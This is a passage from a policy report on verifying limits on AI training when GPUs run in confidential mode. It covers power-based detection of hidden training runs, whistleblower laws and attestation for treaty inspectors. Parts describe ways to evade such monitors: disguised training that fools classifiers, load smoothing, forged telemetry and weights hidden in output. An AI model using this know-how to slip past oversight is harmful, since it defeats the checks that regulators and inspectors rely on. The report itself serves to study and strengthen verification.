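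Lu is also concerned that a cloud company might count as an agent of the government if it had no reason of its own to monitor customers. Constitutional limits on searches could then apply to the company's monitoring. Billing records and electricity readings look fairly safe from this challenge, because the operator needs them anyway. Extra sensors installed only to catch forbidden training runs would be easier to challenge.

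All of this is one author's argument about American law, and judges could disagree. Other countries have different constitutions, and a treaty might require its members to change their laws.

Lu accepts that a government can probably require reports of objective facts, such as how much processing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. She is more critical of demands for subjective judgments. The Commerce Department's draft rule, for example, expected cloud companies to report models according to their dangerous capabilities, but did not explain who would assess those capabilities or how. On a protected machine, an operator would have little evidence of them except the size of the run.

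## Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

An operator who can't read a tenant's program can still measure the electricity it uses from moment to moment. Three studies from 2026 suggest that an operator can use such readings to distinguish ordinary training from inference nearly every time. Deliberately disguised training is harder to catch, although the best disguises are expensive. None of the studies reports turning on confidential mode, so it is unclear how well their results apply to a protected machine.

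### Why training leaves a trace

Running a finished model takes only *forward passes*, in which data goes through the model's layers to produce an answer. Training follows the forward pass with a *backward pass*, which works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then an *optimiser update*, which adjusts the weights. This cycle repeats throughout the run.

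The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But a power meter doesn't measure how much text a GPU has processed, and a GPU heavily loaded with inference can use as much energy as one that is training. Detection therefore also requires data on how power changes over time. The optimiser update is a useful signal because it involves a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that it usually causes a brief dip in the current.

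The pattern is much stronger in a large cluster, where thousands of GPUs compute together and then wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing this load, says that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes a smaller drop of about 30%, with computation filling 55–80% of each cycle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes a spike in power during the exchange. All three describe a repeating pattern, which a detector can look for.

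Some inference looks a lot like training. Before a chatbot writes anything, it processes the prompt, a phase called *prefill* that involves heavy arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. A simple rule based on that ratio would produce many false alarms.

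### Nine readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA's software provides on any recent GPU: utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the CPU. They recorded these once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the job. The readings contain no weights, data or code.

Their collection has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. For every 30-second window, they calculated 166 statistics, including averages, variation and repeating patterns. They then trained a *random forest*, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to recognise training from these statistics.

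The classifier was right about 98.2% of the windows. It flagged 98.9% of those that contained training and 3.06% of those that didn't. With ordinary jobs, it was also more than 99% accurate on a GPU model excluded from its training data, as long as that data covered the other eight. An inspector could therefore develop the classifier on one set of machines and use it on another.

They also spent five rounds disguising training runs, then retraining the classifier to catch them. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. When they left one kind of disguise out of the classifier's training data, it still caught 92% on average, but only about 43% in the hardest case. They had designed that hardest disguise by studying how an earlier version of the classifier worked, so an inspector would have good reason to keep the classifier secret.

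Disguises that spread training over several GPUs had detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because frontier training needs many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a *Rogowski coil*, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. They took about 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings.

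Of the 930 ordinary recordings, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI recordings covered 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A two-stage random forest first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data.

Another 680 recordings covered four kinds of disguised training. The classifier caught three at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of the kind being tested. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule, which looks for the dip during the optimiser update, raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule to add no false alarms on their calibration recordings, but it added some on held-out recordings.

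The 97% figure warrants some caution because the inference recordings contained only prefill, whereas a working chatbot also generates text. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later applied two published versions of the classifier to recordings of a much smaller model on an H200 hosted by the same company. The version trained without examples of disguised training wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but it missed every case of one kind of disguised training. The version trained with such examples caught that kind but also flagged all of the prefill as training. Kimpson's equipment took readings more slowly, so this wasn't an exact replication. Even so, a small change in the workload or the equipment can evidently make a classifier with excellent published results unreliable.

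### A meter for the whole building

Attaching a probe to every GPU in a large data centre would be a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether one meter on the building's electricity supply could detect training instead. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one with Ko and Zhu's model of training power and their own model of inference power.

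Their detector looks for the repeating cycle of computation and communication. This is harder than it sounds because a slow or overheating GPU can delay the whole run, so the length of the cycle drifts. They borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

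V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j. L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much that frequency stands out from the others in the same frame, and λ is a penalty for jumping between frequencies. Training scores highly because its frequency stands out and changes slowly. Ordinary inference gets a low score because its random fluctuations don't form such a path.

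The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training when its threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of windows without a main training run. A simpler test that assumed a fixed frequency had its detection rate fall from 98% to 59% when the frequency drifted slightly. A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

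The tracker searches for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but some real training runs have longer cycles. In Asad and Grunseid's first training test, a step took 13.95 seconds even without confidential mode. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could detect slower cycles by using longer frames, but they didn't test this.

Harmless work can also have a regular cycle. In a separate test, several detection rules mistook five kinds of simulated non-training load for training at least 97% of the time. One of these loads was a regular stream of inference requests. An alarm from a building's meter is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that training is taking place.

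Ordinary engineering could also remove the signal. Power swings are bad for generators and the grid, and *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists software controls, GPU firmware and batteries in the racks as ways to reduce them. If batteries flattened the load completely, the building's meter would show no cycle. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the batteries and the chips, which would require closer access.

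All of this assumes the inspector knows where the data centre is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which isn't unusual enough to identify an AI facility. A secret site could also generate its own electricity.

### What it costs to hide

| Study | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested | Cost of that disguise |
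|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.9% of windows caught, across the whole collection | About 43% caught | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy across training, inference and other work | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Training 34–69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute windows caught | 27% of windows caught, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computing |

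All four of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed, by 28% to 69%. The strongest disguise in the building study doesn't slow the GPUs, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Another version required 267% more computing, and the tracker still detected every run within six hours.

A 93% increase would be very hard to absorb in a frontier run. The hypothetical run described earlier used 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 9 million GPU-days. Disguising it this way would take another 8.4 million GPU-days, compared with 1.17 million for confidential mode at a 13% overhead. The developer would need either almost twice as many chips, which are hard to hide, or about 174 days instead of 90.

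That figure comes from training a model with only 30 million parameters, so the figure for a frontier model could be quite different. Somebody may also find a more efficient disguise. About 13% of the simulated runs with the strongest disguise were still undetected after a full day, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that watching longer wouldn't help with most of those.

### Why most alarms could be false

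Whether Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is accurate enough to act on depends on how common training is. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 windows and 1% of them contain training. The classifier catches 98.9% of the 100 windows with training, or about 99, and wrongly flags 3.06% of the 9,900 without, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are right.

If r is the share of training windows that the classifier catches, f is the share of other windows that it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all windows that contain training, the chance that an alarm is right is

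rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

| Windows with training | True alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of their classifier's alarms were right, but more than half of their runs were training. In a data centre that mostly does inference, a much smaller share of the alarms would be right. If a GPU did no training at all, about 88 of its 2,880 half-minute windows each day would set off false alarms.

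An inspector wouldn't need to investigate each alarm. A frontier training run keeps thousands of GPUs busy for months, so the inspector could wait until a large group of GPUs had triggered alarms for several hours. Kimpson and colleagues do something similar with their building meter by combining results from five-minute windows. A 1% false-alarm rate for each window would give about three false alarms a day at every site, but combining the windows reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days.

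Combining windows works well when the errors are scattered, but not when the classifier always makes the same mistake. One version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier wrongly flagged every window in Kimpson's recordings of prefill, so combining more windows would only have made the inspector more confident in the wrong answer.

### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson avoids part of this problem by checking whether a GPU is doing what its operator declared. The inspector first records the current while the GPU does permitted work. A detector fitted to those recordings then flags anything different, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises.

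He tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. The detector raised no false alarms during the inference, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of around six an hour.

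The method depends heavily on the quality of the reference recordings. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the detector will usually raise constant alarms whenever the GPU does it, so the mistake is easy to notice. It is more dangerous if the operator gets some training into the recordings, because the detector can then miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to check that the detector still responds.

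Recording once isn't enough either. In a smaller experiment, references taken from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A commercial data centre that serves many models would need a lot of recordings, and nobody has tested whether the method is practical at that size.

An alarm here means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation. The operator might have made an honest mistake or had to change its plans.

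### How much hidden computing a meter can rule out

An inspector may also want to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that a power meter is much worse at answering this. They write the power as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used by each operation, and P₀ is the power that the machine uses for everything else. The meter shows only P. On an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, r ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. The same electricity bill could therefore pay for very different amounts of work.

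β is the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The calculated worst case is 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit that may not be achievable in practice, but there is a known way to hide at least 0.41.

At the chip's published 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, 100,000 A100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With β at 1.16, an inspector couldn't exclude 2.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, nearly three times the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. Even with β at 0.41, the inspector couldn't exclude about 1.0 × 10²⁶, which is roughly the threshold.

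If the inspector can re-run the declared work and the operator accepts several other restrictions, β falls to 0.059, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in this example. The inspector could then rule out a hidden run at the threshold, but this requires far more cooperation than installing a meter.

### Whose instrument to trust

| Instrument | Who controls it | How it could mislead an inspector | What the inspector needs |
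|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's built-in readings | Whoever controls the driver and the rest of the software | Someone invents the readings or replays old ones | Protected firmware, signed readings and a way to check the monitoring software |
| A probe on each GPU's cable | The inspector | Someone tampers with the probe or disguises the work | Physical access to every monitored GPU |
| A meter on the building's supply | The inspector | Someone disguises the work, smooths the load or uses another supply | Access to all the supply cables |

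Built-in readings are cheap and detailed, but an inspector who used them would rely on software that the inspected party may control. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. In their paper on hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues say the necessary protections don't yet exist.

Confidential mode changes who could tamper with the readings. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's scenarios, a cloud company monitors a customer who controls only ordinary programs, while the company controls the rest of the machine. In confidential mode, the company would probably depend on the customer for most of the nine readings, and the customer could send false ones.

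Faking the readings of an external meter is much harder because it requires tampering with the meter or changing the electricity that the chips use. A second meter can also expose a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug and found that some disguises made the rest of the machine draw 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during normal work. The GPU's own readings didn't include that extra power.

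External meters also have drawbacks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an inspectorate would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A very fast probe might also reveal more than the inspected party agreed to. They cite earlier research that recovered neural networks' structure and weights from physical emissions, secrets that confidential computing is supposed to protect. A slower probe might be a reasonable compromise. Their classifier was still about 95% accurate after they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second.

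The operator could buy the same probe. No GPU setting can hide the current in the power cable, so the operator might be able to tell whether a tenant is training a model, even with confidential mode on. The tenant's data and weights would be much harder to recover this way.

### The missing test with confidential mode on

The basic cycle of training should persist in confidential mode, because the GPU still does the same arithmetic on unencrypted data. But several details would change, and the classifiers might depend on them.

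Two of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings measure traffic between the GPU and the CPU, which confidential mode encrypts and slows down. Confidential mode also causes launch delays and idle moments, which could make inference look more like training, or the reverse. Chrapek and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation also encrypts the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's white paper does not make clear whether it does. If it does, the optimiser update might also look different, because it depends heavily on memory.

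The changes inside a server would probably cause fewer problems for a building's meter. Even with confidential mode on, the steps in Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts test stayed within the range that the tracker searches. The effect of the slower route between servers is less certain. The route could make the pauses longer and easier to see, or developers might rearrange the work to avoid them.

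Retraining the classifiers on data from protected machines would probably fix many of these problems. A fairly cheap first experiment would be to attach a probe to a GPU that supports confidential mode, run the same training and inference jobs with the mode off and then on, and test whether a classifier trained on one set of recordings works on the other.

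## What staff can learn and report

People can report things that meters don't record, such as what a customer said in a sales meeting or why a developer wanted a particular dataset. Confidential mode hides some of this evidence from the operator's staff. The loss is probably smaller than it seems, because the largest cloud companies already restrict their staff's access to customers' data.

### Three levels of knowledge

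Staff may learn that a large job is running, what kind of job it is, and what it is for. Anyone who works in the building can tell that thousands of GPUs are busy. Identifying the job as model training takes either access to the software or good measurements. The purpose may not be recorded on the machines at all. An administrator who copied the memory of an unprotected server might find training data full of virology papers, which would be a strong hint about the purpose, but ordinary web text would give no clue to what the developer planned to do with the finished model.

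With confidential mode on, the people closest to a rented cluster would typically know the following:

| Person | That a large job exists | What kind of job it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's technician | Yes, at least in their part of the building | Hidden, though power and cooling give clues | Hidden |
| Operator's cloud administrator | Yes | Hidden, though power and network traffic give clues | Hidden |
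| Operator's account manager | Yes, from the contract | Only what the customer says | Only what the customer says |
| Tenant's own administrator | Yes | Yes, unless the tenant locks them out | Often, unless the tenant locks them out |
| Tenant's researcher | Usually | Yes | Usually, at least for their own part of the project |

Confidential computing takes the most access away from the cloud administrator, who could copy the memory of an unprotected machine. The technician can no longer see the performance counters that the server's management controller would otherwise show. The account manager loses no access, because sales staff don't read GPU memory. The support desk may still learn quite a lot about a failing job from a customer who asks for help with it.

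### Does the protection silence witnesses?

The argument that confidential computing reduces the number of potential whistleblowers has four steps:

1. Outsiders, employed by a cloud company, run the machines on which a developer trains its model.
2. Without the protection, these outsiders would learn what the workload contains.
3. The protection prevents this.
4. What they can still see gives them no good ground for a report.

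Some developers run their own data centres and employ the administrators themselves, so there may be no independent staff for confidential computing to hide the work from. Cloud companies can't report on how such sites are used. In a statement on its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) said that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what they do in other companies' clouds. Outside suppliers and repair contractors still visit a private site, but most would learn only that it exists and roughly how big it is.

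Even in a rented cluster, staff may never learn what an unprotected workload contains, because company policy restricts their access. Lu describes the terms of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon doesn't access customers' content without consent unless the law or a binding government order requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train.

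But a policy is a weaker barrier than encryption, because an administrator can break it, and whistleblowers are often willing to break rules. The company can also decide to look. Amazon, for instance, reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its terms of use. Confidential mode would therefore mainly affect the company's own investigators and the rare employee who would have looked despite the policy, neither of whom would find anything readable in memory.

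Some companies might be glad to lose that option. Lu points out that the Commerce Department's draft rule on foreign customers required a cloud company to report only the training runs it knew about, not to search for others. Under a rule like that, a company that can't see its customers' work has less to report.

Confidential mode works against ordinary staff roughly as the argument assumes. The unencrypted links between GPUs in an eight-GPU Hopper server are a gap, but a technician is unlikely to see that traffic by accident, because someone would have to record it deliberately.

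Whether the remaining evidence justifies a report depends mostly on what the law or treaty forbids:

| What the agreement forbids | What a witness needs to know | Could the operator's staff report it in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared clusters above a certain size | That the cluster exists and nobody declared it | Yes |
| Undeclared training runs above a certain size | The size and type of the job, and that nobody declared it | Perhaps, if power and network readings point to training |
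| Training a model for a forbidden purpose | The purpose | Hardly ever, unless the customer talks about it |

Cloud staff would be most useful as witnesses under a limit on cluster size, because encryption can't hide a room full of servers. They would still need to know what the developer has declared. A technician might be certain that 100,000 GPUs are training a model but not know whether the inspectors already know about it. Publishing a list of declared clusters would help, although governments might object to revealing the locations.

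The clues are also spread among different staff, so a single employee may have only one of them. The account manager may remember the customer describing the work as a public chatbot, the facilities staff may notice regular swings in power use, and the network team may notice that the supposed chatbot has almost no internet traffic. Together, these observations would be decent grounds for suspicion.

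### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

In 2025, Microsoft investigated a customer without reading the customer's data. On 6 August, The Guardian reported claims by several people that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid this. An earlier review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the military was breaking them.

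Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. In September, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records contained evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions during the review.

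The business records showed how much the customer used and which services it had bought. The allegation about what the storage was for came from outside Microsoft. Smith thanks The Guardian for its reporting, which relied partly on outside sources with information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

GPU confidential computing wasn't at issue in this case. Neither of Microsoft's statements mentions it, and the obstacle Smith describes is a promise to customers. The case therefore supports the view that policy alone can keep a cloud company ignorant. It also suggests that billing records can be enough to act on, at least once someone with inside knowledge has explained what to look for.

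A company can act against a customer's account without stopping the work. In an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the Israeli military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An unnamed Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official may have been exaggerating, but a company that won't read its customers' data will struggle to recognise the same work under another account, and confidential mode would make this difficult even for a company willing to read the data.

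### The people who build the model

Confidential mode doesn't hide a training run from the people who create it. They must write the program, collect and clean the data, watch the model's errors fall, and decide what the model is for. They can know far more than a cloud administrator could learn from a copy of the memory.

Prominent warnings about AI companies have come from their own staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

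That kind of pressure is a reason to value witnesses from outside the developer. A cloud technician usually has no shares in the developer and no friends on the project. But the technician's employer may earn a great deal from the developer, so reporting could still put the technician's job at risk.

A developer can also use the protection to keep out its own administrators. NVIDIA promotes this use, describing companies that run AI models on their own infrastructure without exposing the data or weights to administrators. For a training run, the developer could build a CVM that nobody can log in to, and set its key server to release the decryption keys only to that exact software. Its administrators would then be in much the same position as a cloud company's administrators.

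The developer can't use confidential computing to shut out all its staff. Somebody still has to write and approve the sealed software, and researchers need to see some of the results to fix problems during training. The developer could divide the work so that the people who prepare the data never see the code and few people know the purpose of the whole project. Organisations divided work to keep secrets long before confidential computing, but the hardware makes the divisions easier to enforce.

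### The same secret run on two clusters

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 GPUs from a cloud company and secretly trains a model that a treaty forbids. The staff numbers here are invented, and we assume for simplicity that everyone on the developer's side knows what the model is for.

| Group | People | Know that the job exists | Could know its type and purpose, mode off | Could know its type and purpose, mode on |
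|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's technicians, sales and billing staff | 210 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company's administrators | 30 | 30 | 30, if they look and the contents reveal it | 0 |
| Developer's administrators | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20, or 0 if the developer locks them out |
| Developer's researchers, data teams and managers | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 420 | 420 | 210 | 180, or 160 with the lockout |

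Confidential mode reduces the number of people who could know the purpose from 210 to 180. The 30 people it excludes are the only ones who don't work for the developer.

How much this matters depends on how likely each group is to talk. Let a be the chance that any one of the developer's 180 people reports the run, and b the chance that any one of the 30 cloud administrators both looks at the workload and reports it. If they all decide independently, the chance of at least one report about the purpose is

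1 − (1 − a)¹⁸⁰ × (1 − b)³⁰.

Confidential mode sets b to zero.

| Chance for each of the developer's people (a) | Chance for each cloud administrator (b) | At least one report, mode off | At least one report, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 19% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 82% | 16% |

The protection makes a big difference only if the cloud administrators are much more likely to report the run than the developer's own staff. This seems doubtful at a large cloud company, since most administrators would obey the policy and never look. It is more plausible if the developer has chosen its staff for loyalty or pays them very well.

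On a government-owned cluster, the people in the same 420 jobs all work for the state, which has vetted them and can imprison them for talking. If each person's chance of reporting is 0.1%, the chance of at least one report about the run's purpose is 19% with confidential mode off and 16% with it on. Locking out the project's own administrators as well reduces it to 15%. Confidential mode makes little difference here because there were no independent witnesses to remove.

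In this example, a rented cluster in confidential mode hides the run's purpose about as well as the state's own cluster does, but it is much worse at hiding the run's existence. The cloud company still has 240 employees who know that somebody has rented 100,000 GPUs. With its own cluster, the only comparable groups outside the state's control are suppliers and perhaps the power company. A government that wanted complete secrecy would therefore still have a good reason to build its own site.

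In practice, employees don't decide independently whether to report. A worried employee may persuade others to come forward, and a single prosecution may deter everyone.

### What the law protects

Somebody who reports a run may lose their job, and American whistleblower laws protect against this unevenly. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and seldom cover warnings about AI safety. Most states protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception.

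California added protections for AI workers in September 2025 through SB 53. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the law applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or have begun training one on that scale. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify.

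California's new protection for warnings about catastrophic risks would cover almost no one at a cloud company. The Labor Code section published by FindLaw prohibits retaliation by frontier developers, so a company that only rents out chips falls outside it. The definitions, also on FindLaw, cover only employees, not contractors, and only those whose job involves "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks courts could read this broadly enough to include a developer's information-security staff, but a technician who replaces failed GPUs would probably not qualify.

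The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades control. Someone who had seen only a protected cluster's power readings could hardly form a reasonable belief about any of these risks.

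An older Californian rule is more useful to cloud staff. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it as protecting an employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation of the law. LawAI says the rule covers employees in every industry and now includes violations of SB 53. Neither describes it as limited to the employer's own violations, so it probably also protects a cloud employee who reports a customer. But a secret training run might not break any law. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before it releases a model, so a developer that keeps its model secret might never have to publish one.

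The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 suits cloud staff better. It covers contractors as well as employees, and breaches by other organisations they deal with through work, such as customers. The witness needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. LawAI notes that the directive also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. Like California's older rule, however, it applies only to breaches of existing law. The EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act.

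The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would close most of the gap. It defines employers broadly enough to include cloud companies and subcontractors, and it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, so a technician might be protected for reporting that confidential mode was off when it should have been on.

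Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, after Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. In June, Grassley and a colleague had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

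| Law | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover a cloud company's staff? | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general rule | In force | Employees only | Reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke the law |
| SB 53's protection for risk warnings | In force | Only certain safety staff, and only if the company is itself a frontier developer | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
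| EU directive | In force | Employees and contractors | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Employees and contractors | Reasonable belief in a violation, a security lapse or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

All four require a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. The text of the American bill is stricter than Luskin's description in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says it requires only good faith. An honest hunch without evidence might not be enough. A cloud employee who had heard a customer describe its work as inference, and had seen readings typical of training, would have an arguable case if lying about this were illegal. An employee who knew only that the cluster was enormous would have a much weaker case, unless its size broke a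 rule.

Legal protection also depends on whom a witness tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues. The bill lists regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company. Neither list includes newspapers, though a newspaper report led to Microsoft's second review, and neither mentions an international inspectorate. A court might decide that a treaty body counts as a "regulatory agency" under the bill, but a technician shouldn't have to risk a career on that. A treaty that relied on witnesses would need its members to explicitly protect reports to its inspectors.

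Cloud staff can more easily help enforce rules about who may use chips than rules about what a model is for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 about a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. An account manager might recognise a forbidden customer from the contract and the payments, even if the GPUs were in confidential mode.

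These laws would do little to protect a witness at a secret government site. The government that ordered the run would also control the courts and the police, so the witness would probably have to leave the country before talking to an inspector.

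## Attestation as evidence for a treaty inspector

Suppose a treaty bans large training runs but allows inference with approved models, and an operator declares that its 10,000 GPUs run only approved inference. Gloria Z suggests that the operator could let an inspector request attestation reports from all its machines, much as a user's phone does before connecting to a private chatbot. The inspector would learn which software each machine had loaded, without seeing prompts or weights. An auditor outside government could use the same method to check that the government isn't using AI for surveillance.

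### Four premises

The reports show that the operator is obeying the treaty only if all of these are true:

1. The reports are genuine.
2. They cover everything that determines how the software behaves.
3. The software they describe obeys the treaty.
4. They account for every chip and all of its working time.

A state that owns the hardware may be able to forge attestation reports. Reports can also omit settings, as WhatsApp's auditors found with its reports. Even if the reports are genuine and thorough, the inspector still has to judge the software and look for missing chips.

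In most verification schemes, the operator declares its work and a verifier checks the declarations. A declaration might state that a certain server used model M on data X at a certain time to produce output Y, with hashes in place of the private material. Gloria Z sets three tests for the declarations. *Accuracy* means the work happened as declared. *Policy-adherence* means the rules allow it. *Completeness* means the declarations omit at most a small, known amount of computing.

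Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheat would target the weakest check. If an inspector has a 99% chance of spotting a false declaration but a 10% chance of noticing a missing one, a careful cheat would leave out the declaration and face only about a 10% chance of being caught.

### Judging the software

Since a hash can't show whether a program obeys the treaty, reviewers have to read the source code. To make their job easier, Gloria Z recommends keeping the software inside the CVM to a minimum, with no remote login and no tools for installing other programs, so that nobody can add a training program later. Reviewers would also want to confirm that the program checks each model against the approved list and can't skip its safety filters.

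A program that can only run inference with a few listed models is fairly easy to approve. But AI companies often release new models and change their software to run them, so reviewers would have to keep checking new versions.

It is unclear how much the reviewers would need to see. Gloria Z thinks the weights and prompts might stay secret, because the program only does arithmetic with them, but she acknowledges that reviewers might not be able to judge the software without knowing more about the model. Baker and colleagues describe tricks that reviewers would have to rule out. An operator could hide forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that nobody sees it arrive. It could also write a fake training program that copies finished weights out of its "training data" instead of learning anything.

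Work on checking the model itself is more advanced. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several projects that use TEEs to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety-test results. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Such a test doesn't reveal the developer's weights to the tester or the tester's questions to the developer.

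### The second virtual machine

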